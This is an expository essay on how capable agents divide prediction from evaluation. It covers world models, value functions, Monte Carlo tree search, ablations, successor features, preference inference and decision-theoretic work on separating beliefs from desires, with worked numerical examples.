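# The division of labor between prediction and evaluation in capable agents

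## World models, value functions, search and pruning

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes a situation, acts, and then faces the resulting situation. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that edits files and runs commands until a piece of software works. To choose well, an agent has to predict what its actions would lead to and judge which outcomes are better. It also has to decide which options to examine, because there are nearly always too many to check them all. Engineers often give these jobs to separate components, so they can remove one or replace it with a better one and measure how much the agent's competence changes. The same experiments could help show whether failures of alignment, in which a capable system pursues something its designers did not want, start mostly in the component that judges outcomes.

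### The parts of an agent

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, sets out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. It consists of states (in chess, board positions), actions (moves), the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, rewards, and a discount factor. A reward is the number an agent receives for what just happened. In chess it is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

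An agent that chased only the next reward would be hopeless at chess, where almost every reward is zero. What it tries to maximize is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that acts as a flying base station for phone users while its battery runs low. Suppose staying put earns 10 now and nothing afterwards, because the drone loses power, while leaving to recharge earns 0 now and 8 in each of the next two steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth 10 and recharging is worth 7.2 + 6.48 = 13.68. With $\gamma = 0$, recharging is worth 0, so the drone stays and loses power.

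A policy is a rule or network that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A world model predicts what will happen next, given a situation and an action; formally, it is the table of transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$. In a board game, the rules are a perfect world model, and the programmer can supply them. Elsewhere, the agent has to learn a model or act without one.

A value function, written $V(s)$, estimates the total future reward to expect from state $s$ if the agent keeps following its policy. The action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the same estimate for taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. One formula, due in essence to the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the pieces together:

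$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V(s')$$

The value of an action, $Q$, is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. The world model supplies $P$, the probability of each next state, and the evaluator supplies $V$, the value of each state. "Evaluator" here means any component that scores situations, actions or answers as better or worse. An agent can also learn $Q$ directly from experience, without using $P$. Such agents are called "model-free", and they have no separate world model for an experimenter to remove.

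### Looking ahead in a tree

The formula covers only one step. Search applies it repeatedly to examine several possible futures before committing to an action. These futures form a tree with the current state at the root, a branch for each action, and further branches for what could follow. If every state offers $w$ actions and the search goes $d$ steps deep, the tree has $w^d$ leaves, which quickly becomes too many to examine. A chess player in the middle of a game has around 35 moves to choose from, and a Go player has around 200. Plaat puts the number of possible positions at about $10^{47}$ for chess and $10^{170}$ for Go.

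Programs cannot search to the end of the game, so they stop early and use an evaluator to score the positions where they stopped. This design goes back to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. The search also makes up for a weakness in the evaluator, because it finds captures on the next move that scoring the current position alone would miss.

In a small game tree, an agent can play move A or move B, and its evaluator scores positions from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The evaluator gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, so an agent that stops there plays A. If the agent looks one reply deeper, it finds that the opponent can answer A by reaching a position worth 0.2 or 0.7 to the agent, and can answer B by reaching one worth 0.45 or 0.8. A competent opponent picks whatever is worst for the agent, so A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.45, and the agent should play B. This rule, which takes the maximum at the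 agent's turns and the minimum at the opponent's, is called minimax. The evaluator is the same in both decisions. The choice changed because the world model supplied the opponent's replies, and scoring them showed that 0.6 was far too high for A.

Pruning means leaving some options unexamined, or examining them less, to save effort. Some pruning is risk-free. Suppose the agent searches B first and finds it is worth 0.45, then searches A and finds the reply worth 0.2. A can't be worth more than 0.2, so the agent can skip A's other reply. Alpha-beta search, which chess programs have used for decades, prunes this way and always returns the same value as full minimax. It saves the most effort when it tries good moves first. If the agent had started with A, it would have had to score all four replies. According to Plaat's formula, in the best case alpha-beta examines only 1,999 of the million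 leaves in a tree with ten moves per position and six levels.

Other kinds of pruning can discard good moves, and even careful evaluation cannot recover them because the search never considers them. Before 2006, Go programs typically used rules of thumb to list a few plausible moves and searched only those. According to Plaat, these lists left out too many good moves.

### Monte Carlo tree search

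The method that changed computer Go, and that AlphaGo and its successors rely on, is Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. It grows the tree one node at a time, over hundreds or thousands of short simulations, and spends most of them where the results so far look good. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of versions that use neural networks, divides each simulation into four phases:

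1. Select. Start at the root and walk down the tree built so far, at each state taking the action with the highest selection score, until the walk comes to an action that no simulation has tried.
2. Expand. Use the world model to find the state this action leads to, and add that state to the tree.
3. Evaluate. Estimate the value of the new state. Early programs played random moves to the end of the game and noted who won; later ones ask a value function.
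4. Back up. Carry the result back up the path to the root, and for every action along it update the visit count $N$ and the average value $Q$.

When the search budget runs out, the agent usually plays the action with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, because a high average can come from a few lucky simulations.

Everything then depends on the selection score. The classic version, UCT, adds to an action's win rate a bonus that is large when the action has had few visits:

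$$\frac{w_a}{n_a} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

Here $w_a$ is the number of wins among the action's $n_a$ visits, $n$ is the number of visits to the parent state, and $C$ sets how much the search explores. If one simulation through move a wins and one through move b loses, then with $C = 1$ move a scores 1.83 and move b scores 0.83, so the next simulation goes through a. UCT starts with no estimate of which moves are better, and it tries every move at least once.

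Newer programs do have an opinion. A policy prior is a policy's first guess about which actions are promising, a probability $P(s,a)$ for each, and it goes into the bonus. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the version that their agent MuZero uses:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

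The factor $c$ starts at about 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of visits. The first term evaluates the action by averaging the value function's estimates, along with any rewards on the way, over the futures explored after it. The second term steers and prunes the search. It is proportional to the prior, grows as the search visits other actions, and shrinks as the search visits this one. The same method is still in use. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes selection by current value estimates and visit counts, often with a prior policy.

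This pruning is soft, since the search eventually tries even an action with a small prior, but that can take many simulations. In the example of moves A and B, suppose A has a prior of 0.99 and B a prior of 0.01, A's average stays at its true 0.2, and an untried action counts as 0, as in MuZero. B then gets its first visit after about 420 simulations. From that point B looks clearly better and gets all the visits, but the agent doesn't choose it until it has more visits than A. That takes about 840 simulations in total, more than the 800 MuZero runs per move in board games. If B's prior is 0.001, its first visit comes after about 14,000 simulations. With even priors, the search tries both moves within the first few.

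Tree search can back up an average where minimax takes a minimum because the selection rule favors the opponent's stronger replies. A's two replies average 0.45, but that would be A's value only if the opponent chose at random. At the opponent's turns, the rule selects moves from the opponent's side, so the reply worth 0.2 gets most of the visits and A's average falls toward 0.2. With UCT, the estimate provably converges to the minimax value. Averaging may even help when the evaluator is a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, argues that a network's errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions, whereas minimax carries the largest error to the root.

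### Breaking one part at a time

With the tree of A and B it is easy to damage a single component and leave the others intact.

| Fault | Value of A after search | Value of B after search | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.45 | B |
| Evaluator scores the 0.45 position as 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |
| World model misses the reply worth 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | A |
| Policy prior prunes B | 0.2 | never examined | A |

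Someone who sees only the move cannot tell which part failed, because the blunder is the same each time, but the agent's internal estimates differ. An agent with the faulty world model expects 0.7 from A, and its estimate drops sharply as soon as the opponent plays the missing reply. An agent with the faulty evaluator or the faulty prior expects 0.2 from A and gets it. Telling those two apart requires checking what the search recorded for B. Both checks require access to the agent's internal estimates, which an agent built as one large network may not keep in a readable form.

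Some evaluation errors don't affect the agent's choice of move. If the evaluator underrated the 0.45 position by less than 0.25, the agent would still play B. Scoring the 0.7 position as 0.99 would not change the move either, because the opponent would not allow that position. An evaluator's average error over many positions is therefore only a rough guide to the quality of the agent's moves.

A more reliable test is to repair one part and see whether the agent's move changes. If all three faulty agents get a correct evaluator, only the one whose evaluator was broken switches to B.

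### Ablations, other evaluators and Elo

Researchers run the same kind of test on real systems, usually by ablation, in which they remove or replace one component and measure how performance changes. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) compares the full MuZero agent with variants that use tree search only to compute the policy's training targets, or only to pick moves during training. Hamrick and colleagues point out that planning and learning usually improve each other, so a network trained alongside a search has already absorbed some of what the search found. Switching the search off after training therefore measures only what it still adds to the finished agent, and measuring what it contributed from the start requires training a second agent without it.

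Other evaluators besides value functions can be treated the same way. A reward model is a network that learns to imitate human or other judgments of quality. Developers use its scores as the reward when they train another system, typically a language model. (Writers on planning also use "reward model" for the part of a world model that predicts the next reward.) A verifier is a program or model that judges whether a proposed answer is correct, for example by running code against tests.

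In games, the results of ablations usually come as Elo ratings, a scale that the chess master and physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 points gives 0.76 and 400 points gives 0.91, so each further hundred points buys less in expected score than the hundred before. A rating also holds only within the pool of opponents that produced it. Comparing losses of Elo across games is riskier still: Silver and colleagues note that draws are so common in high-level chess that they tend to compress the scale relative to shogi (Japanese chess) or Go, and removing the same component could cost fewer points in chess for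 that reason alone.

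## Whether prediction and evaluation can be told apart

A value function predicts future reward, so the reward that follows can show it to be right or wrong. For example, a network that outputs 0.45 for a chess position is forecasting how games from that position tend to end. Prediction and evaluation therefore both produce forecasts, and if they differ, it must be in what those forecasts depend on.

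### Changing the reward

A simple test is to change only the reward. A correct world model stays correct, because the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ contain no reward, but a correct value function generally becomes wrong. For example, the drone had to choose between staying put, worth 10, and leaving to recharge, worth 13.68. If an emergency leads the operator to pay three times as much for service right now, staying becomes worth 30. The drone's model of its battery is still correct, because the battery drains as before. But its old estimate of 10 for staying is wrong, and if the drone still relies on it, it will leave to recharge when it should stay.

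If we then restore the old pay and fit a bigger battery, the world model becomes wrong, since it still predicts that the drone will lose power. The value estimates become wrong too, because staying no longer ends the drone's earnings, but the pay schedule is still correct.

| Component | After a change of reward | After a change in how the world works |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Still correct | Wrong |
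| Reward function | Wrong | Still correct |
| Value function | Wrong | Wrong |

A value function therefore mixes predictive and evaluative information, and the test identifies the world model as the part that contains only predictive information. The test is useful mainly when the change of reward reorders the outcomes, because doubling every reward makes every value wrong without altering any choice. A learned world model can also fail the test if it learned only to predict value and retained no other information about its environment.

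### A proof checker, a rating model and a policy prior

A proof checker is a program that reads a formal proof and accepts it only if each line follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Suppose a developer has been rewarding a system for any valid proof and now wants short ones. The checker's verdicts are still true, so by the test its output belongs with the world model, as a fact about proofs. Yet the checker is still working as an evaluator, because the system uses its verdicts to choose among answers, and choosing by validity alone now lets long proofs through. An evaluator is defined by how its output is used, so even a perfectly accurate predictor can be a bad evaluator after the goal changes. The mistake is then the decision to use validity as the reward.

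A model that predicts human ratings is harder to classify as prediction or evaluation. Its forecasts stay correct if the developer starts rewarding factual accuracy instead of high ratings, but they become wrong if the raters' tastes change. Raters are people, so a change in their tastes is a change in the world, but it is also a change of reward if the developer has defined the reward as "whatever the raters say". The test therefore gives a clear answer only after someone has specified the reward.

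Policy priors can also be either predictive or evaluative. A prior learned from the agent's own searches gives poor guidance after the reward changes, so it is evaluative even though it never scores an outcome. A prior trained to imitate human players still correctly predicts what humans play after the same change. The two networks could have the same design and even the same weights, but they differ in whether their output is supposed to match good play under the agent's reward or the play of humans.

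### Value as predicted features times weights

In one kind of agent the two ingredients of value come apart exactly. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward that is a weighted sum of measurable features of each step:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features, such as food eaten and water drunk, and $w$ lists how much each is worth. Because the return is a sum of rewards, the weights factor out of it:

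$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\phi_{t+2} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3} + \dots\right]$$

The successor features $\psi^\pi$ predict how much of each feature the agent will encounter if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$. They generalize an idea Peter Dayan published in 1993. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also assumes a linear reward and relates its method to the same factoring.

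Barreto and colleagues mention an animal whose desire for food and water shifts with hunger and thirst. Some made-up numbers illustrate how the formula handles this. At the orchard the animal eats 3 units of food and then gets nothing more. At the river it drinks 2 units of water and, one step later, eats 1 unit of food. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and features in the order (food, water), the predictions are $\psi = (3, 0)$ for the orchard and $\psi = (0.9, 2)$ for the river. A hungry animal with weights $(1, 0.2)$ values the orchard at 3 and the river at 1.3, so it prefers the orchard. A thirsty one with weights $(0.2, 1)$ values the orchard at 0.6 and the river at 2.18, so it prefers the river even though the predictions are the same.

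The predictions still depend partly on the old reward. Suppose the animal could drink 2 more units of water at the river's second step instead of eating. A hungry animal would eat, and the figure of 0.9 comes from that policy. A thirsty animal should keep drinking, which makes the river worth $2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3.8$. As *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, the order in which rewards arrive depends on the current policy as well as on the environment, so $\psi$ partly reflects the reward that the policy was meant to earn. Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies and taking the best value for each action under the new weights. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored one, up to approximation error. An animal that had also stored successor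 features for a policy of drinking twice would immediately value the river at 3.8.

The factoring doesn't separate prediction from evaluation if the features are poorly chosen. Any reward fits the formula if the reward itself is the only feature and its weight is 1, but then $\psi$ is just $Q$. The split is useful when the features describe things whose worth can change while the things themselves stay the same.

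### Three planners that act alike

All this assumes that someone can look at $\psi$ and $w$. An observer who sees only actions has a much harder task. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an observer trying to infer a person's reward function from behavior, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. They model the person as a reward function and a planner that turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the person's complete policy and exactly how the environment works.

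Even so, very different pairs of planner and reward function fit the same policy. The game agent that plays move B, worth 0.45, over move A, worth 0.2, may have a rational planner and a reward for winning. It may instead have an anti-rational planner and a reward for losing, and reliably pick the worst move for that reward. Or it may have no preferences and a planner that outputs the same policy whatever the reward. To put the anti-rational case in symbols, suppose $p(R) = \pi$ and define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore its input.

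Watching a rational agent in enough environments resolves some ambiguities about reward, but more observation doesn't resolve this one, because the anti-rational planner's two errors cancel in every environment. The resulting losses can be large. If an assistant can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is one under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

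An obvious fix is Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length of the shortest program that outputs a planner-reward pair. Applying the planner to the reward reproduces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. The fixed planner with zero reward is the policy plus a short instruction to ignore the reward, so its complexity is close to the minimum. The anti-rational pair is the rational pair plus two minus signs, so simplicity can't determine even the sign of the reward. These results hold only for reasonable programming languages, because a language could be contrived to write the true pair as the single character "0".

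Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the pair people would call reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person's verdict can depend on the order of the questions. The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The shortest program for a person's behavior might well work by computing what the person wants and how to get it, just as the shortest program for a chess engine's moves is surely something like the engine, not a list of moves for $10^{47}$ positions. In that case the reasonable pair would be about as simple as its rivals.

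But it would only tie with them, because the fixed planner can contain the whole engine, including its search and evaluator, with all of it labeled "planner". We may learn a lot from a short program about how behavior is produced and still not know which parts to label "planner" and which to label "reward".

People often infer each other's wishes and agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative" assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites their result for the claim that preferences can't be inferred from behavior alone, which leaves open inferring them from behavior together with such assumptions. It is reasonable to assume that a chess engine that beats champions plays to win, but when an AI system's goals are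 in doubt, an assumption about them begs the question.

### Betting on rain

Decision theorists met a similar problem when they tried to measure beliefs. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving £1 if it rains tomorrow and £2 if it stays dry. If they value a pound equally in either weather, then $p \times 1 = (1-p) \times 2$, so they believe the probability of rain is $p = 2/3$. But they may instead think rain and dry weather are equally likely, and value money twice as much in the rain because they would have to pay for a taxi home. Both options are then worth $\tfrac12 \times 2$, and the two explanations imply the same choices for every other bet on the weather.

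The general problem is state-dependent utility, in which what a prize is worth depends on the state of the world that comes with it. A choice reveals only the product of a state's probability $\pi(s)$ and the utility $u_s(x)$ of prize $x$ in that state. Multiply the first by any positive number $a(s)$ and divide the second by the same number, and the product is unchanged:

$$\pi(s)\,u_s(x) = \big[\pi(s)\,a(s)\big]\cdot\left[\frac{u_s(x)}{a(s)}\right]$$

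After rescaling so that they add up to 1, the new first factors are a perfectly good set of probabilities.

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a case from the economist Robert Aumann. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and she wants to know what he really thinks of her chances. Suppose he thinks they are even, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. He would then bet as if her chance of survival were 2/3, and she might agree to the operation because of that number. Leonard Savage's theorem derives a unique probability from consistent preferences, but only if utility doesn't vary with the state, so it doesn't prevent this mistake.

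Savage's answer was to redescribe the prizes, so that "£50 and she lives" and "£50 and she dies" are different prizes. Baccelli objects that the method then needs preferences over impossible options, such as one that delivers "£50 and she lives" even if the operation fails. Another approach is to observe what people do when they can influence the event, but Mr. Smith can't influence this one. Baccelli favors a method by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, which uses people's preferences about hypothetical options to determine utility, after which the beliefs can be factored out. This method relies on evidence other than choices. Some decision theorists prefer to work with the product of probability and utility without separating them. The product is enough to predict many choices, so this is sensible for predicting bets, but Mrs. Smith needs the probability itself.

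### Desire as belief

In both of these problems, belief and desire are distinct, but the observer can't separate them. One philosophical proposal is that they are not distinct, because wanting something is just believing, to some degree, that it would be good. If that were right, evaluation would be a kind of prediction. David Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1988), defends the opposite view, which goes back to David Hume, that people act on their desires and use their beliefs only to satisfy those desires.

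Lewis argues against the equation $V(A) = P(\mathring{A})$, where $A$ is any proposition, $V(A)$ is how strongly a rational person desires it on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\mathring{A}$ is the proposition that $A$ is good. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) restates a simpler version of his argument from 1996, which adds the premise that learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how desirable $A$ is (invariance). Together the equation and the premise imply $P(\mathring{A}\,|\,A) = P(\mathring{A})$, so whether $A$ is good must be probabilistically independent of whether it is true, but ordinary learning can destroy this independence.

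Let $A$ be "the town builds a bridge", and suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to $A$ and 1/2 to its being good, and treats the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has probability 1/4. Now the person learns that at least one of the two is true. Three combinations remain, each with probability 1/3. The bridge is good in two of them, so the person's desire for it rises to 2/3. The town builds the bridge in two of them, but it is good in only one of those, so the desire would fall to 1/2 if the person then learned that the town had built it. That drop would violate invariance. The person has to give up the equation, invariance or the standard rule for updating on evidence, and Lewis gives up the equation.

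Most replies attack the premise or the meaning of "good". Bradley and List divide propositions into factual and evaluative ones. If a person's beliefs about the two kinds are independent, then learning facts never disturbs beliefs about what is good, and the equation and invariance can both hold. If the two kinds are correlated, a change of desire on learning a fact is just what one should expect. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) objects that invariance contradicts the very decision theory Lewis used, Richard Jeffrey's, in which desirability can be read as the value of a piece of news. In that theory

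$$P(B)\,V(B) + P(\neg B)\,V(\neg B) = V(T)$$

where $T$ is a proposition certain to be true and $V(T)$ is a constant. As $B$ becomes certain, $V(B)$ must approach $V(T)$, because there is no news in what one already knows. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, let the proposition $\mathring{A}$ itself depend on the agent's state of mind, so that it shifts as the agent learns. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy a victory, since nothing then makes $\mathring{A}$ a claim that $A$ is objectively good.

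Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the equation with a milder one, in which a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its *expected* goodness. He argues that both followers and opponents of Hume can accept this version and that it is consistent with decision theory. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that this version, when combined with three other reasonable-looking conditions, also holds only in trivial cases.

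Lewis's argument is thus a problem for one exact equation, and it depends heavily on a disputed premise. It doesn't prove that every agent must separate its evaluations from its predictions. Broome's version has the same form as a value function, with goodness in place of reward. Even an agent that fits it perfectly needs something to determine what counts as good, and in a reinforcement learning agent the reward does that.

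### Changing beliefs and rewards separately

The most direct way to tell prediction from evaluation is to open the system and read or swap its parts, as ablations of game programs do. But the programmers labeled those parts, and a brain or a single large network has no such labels. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help to infer preferences. Byrnes guessed that it would not without a function that takes in the brain model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

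The other way is to intervene and see what changes. Give each of the three planners from the game example a new reward, once in favor of move A and once in favor of move B:

| Agent | Under its original reward | Given a reward that favors A | Given a reward that favors B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner | B | A | B |
| Anti-rational planner | B | B | A |
| Fixed policy | B | B | B |

The three agents, which behaved identically before, can now be told apart by their behavior. New information with the reward held fixed separates only the fixed policy from the two planners. If the agents learn that the opponent has a decisive reply to B, the rational planner switches to A, and so does the anti-rational one, because its two errors still cancel. A policy that ignores the news stays with B. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of response to define an agent,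 roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. However, a fixed policy may already include a response to every message the agent could receive, in which case new information alone won't distinguish it from the planners.

Without interventions, an agent's past behavior only partly reveals how it will behave in a new environment, even under the generous assumption that a world model guides it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes this assumption and derives bounds on what past behavior can reveal.

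Changing an agent's information lets an experimenter separate its beliefs from its desires only if the experimenter knows what the agent ends up believing. Suppose the two people who are indifferent between £1 in rain and £2 in dry weather see evidence that halves the odds of rain. The first person's odds fall from 2:1 to 1:1, and the second's from 1:1 to 1:2. The second still values money twice as much in rain, so both are now indifferent between equal amounts, and their choices still don't distinguish them. If both instead accept a forecast of a 50% chance of rain, the first is indifferent between equal amounts, while the second still needs £2 in dry weather to match £1 in rain. But the experimenter has to assume that both believed the forecast.

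New information must also not change the agent's values, which is the independence that Bradley and List describe. Telling a language model that a server belongs to a hospital changes what it should expect to happen if the server goes down. It may also change what the model thinks its user wants, in which case the experimenter has changed two things at once.

Changing the reward works as a test only if the new reward reaches the part of the agent that evaluates. A network that received reward only during training has no input for a new one, so it will behave as before, and an experimenter could mistake it for the fixed policy in the table. Retraining the network on the new reward can also alter its predictions, because prediction and evaluation may use the same weights. A partial check is to compare the outcomes the network predicts for the same set of actions before and after retraining.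 If they differ, the experiment changed more than the reward.

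## How much of the world a capable agent has to model

Model-free agents can act well without a separate world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and argued that intelligent behavior needs no internal model at all, because the world is its own best model. But an agent can learn how its world works without storing that knowledge in a separate part. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent must learn this if it is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. They work out the environment from the agent's policy and goals they choose for it, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew the policy and the environment and tried to work out what the agent wanted.

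### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

The theorem applies to a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, such as eventually reaching a certain state, and no rewards. Goals can form a chain, in which the agent has to achieve one before the next, and an "or" can join several chains, so that completing any of them is enough. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of links in its longest chain.

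The agent doesn't have to be perfect. The theorem assumes a failure rate $\delta$ such that, for every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible policy succeeds})$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, for example, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best policy would.

Suppose we want to know how likely the drone is to dock when it tries to land on a charging pad. The true probability is 0.3, but we can only watch what the drone does. We give it the goal of either turning left now and then docking in at most $k$ of the next ten attempts, or turning right now and then docking in more than $k$ of them. The turn doesn't affect the docking, so it only commits the drone to one half of the goal. With $k = 2$, the chance of docking at most $k$ times is 0.38, so a perfect agent turns right. With $k = 3$, that chance is 0.65, so it turns left. It switches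 at 3 out of 10, so we estimate the probability as 0.3. In general, a perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average, so more attempts give a more precise estimate.

A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much. With $\delta = 0.5$ the drone may already turn left at $k = 2$, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, and it may hold out until $k = 4$. The estimate is then 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole table of transition probabilities, with an error of at most

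$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability, $\hat P$ the estimate and $n$ the depth. Each attempt adds two links to the chain and the first turn adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For $P = 0.3$ the formula gives these limits:

| Failure rate | Depth 21 | Depth 201 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
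| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.458 | 0.145 | 0.046 |

An agent that achieves very long goals only a tenth as often as possible must still encode the world as accurately as a perfect agent with goals a tenth as deep. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an accident has probability $P = 0.001$, a perfect agent with goals of depth 201 could be off by 0.003, three times the true probability, so it might not have learned whether the accident can happen at all.

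### Where the theorem stops

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. It would choose the better action whether the success rates were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices on such goals don't bound any transition probability. The theorem also requires an agent that accepts many different goals. A chess program that only plays to win has one goal, so the theorem doesn't imply that it contains a full model of chess.

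The "world model" in the theorem is information that someone could compute from the policy. The agent might not use it to plan, and it might not be stored in any one place. A network that simulates the future would satisfy the theorem, but so would an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation. So the proof doesn't identify a particular component that an experimenter could remove.

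*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent can't avoid learning its world by acting at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. At one half the method fails, because an agent that tosses a coin between left and right always does at least half as well as the best policy, and its choices reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, or none of it. There is no time limit, so a drone that wanders blindly will eventually make its ten attempts, and it can achieve the goal without detecting that it has. The first turn is the only decision that requires knowledge. If the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, the agent no longer has to know the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false. The theorem is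 therefore suggestive at best for most real agents, which see little of their surroundings and have deadlines.

The goals can at least be simpler than "at most $k$ out of ten". An experimenter can have the drone choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. A perfect drone prefers three failed dockings in a row (probability 0.343) to one success (0.3), but one success to four failures in a row (0.240). Those two choices show that the docking probability is between 0.276 and 0.318. Cifuentes proves that such two-way goals are enough to recover the whole model.

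Richens and colleagues used goals of this kind in their experiments. They generated random worlds of 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. At every depth the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because they did well on average. Deeper goals hardly reduced the error for the least experienced agents, which was still 0.155 at depth 600. Presumably the method had by then recovered the agents' own world models, which were inaccurate.

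The tested agents all planned with an explicit world model, which the experimenters hid from the extraction method. The experiments therefore confirm that the method can recover a model the agent is known to have, but they don't test whether a model-free agent acquires one.

In a variant of the theorem, the agent chooses well by the standards of its own world model, and the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. Bets on rain could not isolate a person's beliefs because the person's values were also unknown. Here the experimenter supplies the goal, so only the beliefs are unknown. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents this way and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. But this relies on the agent pursuing the goal it is given. If it pursues something else, the procedure still works through to an answer,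 and the probabilities it returns may not match the agent's world model.

### Models that only get the values right

An agent with few goals can manage with much less. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a model has to get right if its only purpose is to help compute values. For them a model consists of a reward function and transition probabilities. Together with a policy $\pi$, it turns any value function $v$ into an updated one:

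$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

where the policy chooses $a$ and the model supplies the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. This is the Bellman formula for $Q$, averaged over the policy's actions. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions can use either model and notice no difference.

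Two quite different worlds can therefore share one adequate model. Suppose the drone flies toward a roof with two charging pads, and the wind decides where it comes down:

| Where the drone lands | Probability in world 1 | Probability in world 2 | Value if only charging matters | Value if the users are near the north pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North pad | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| South pad | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10 | 0 |
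| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

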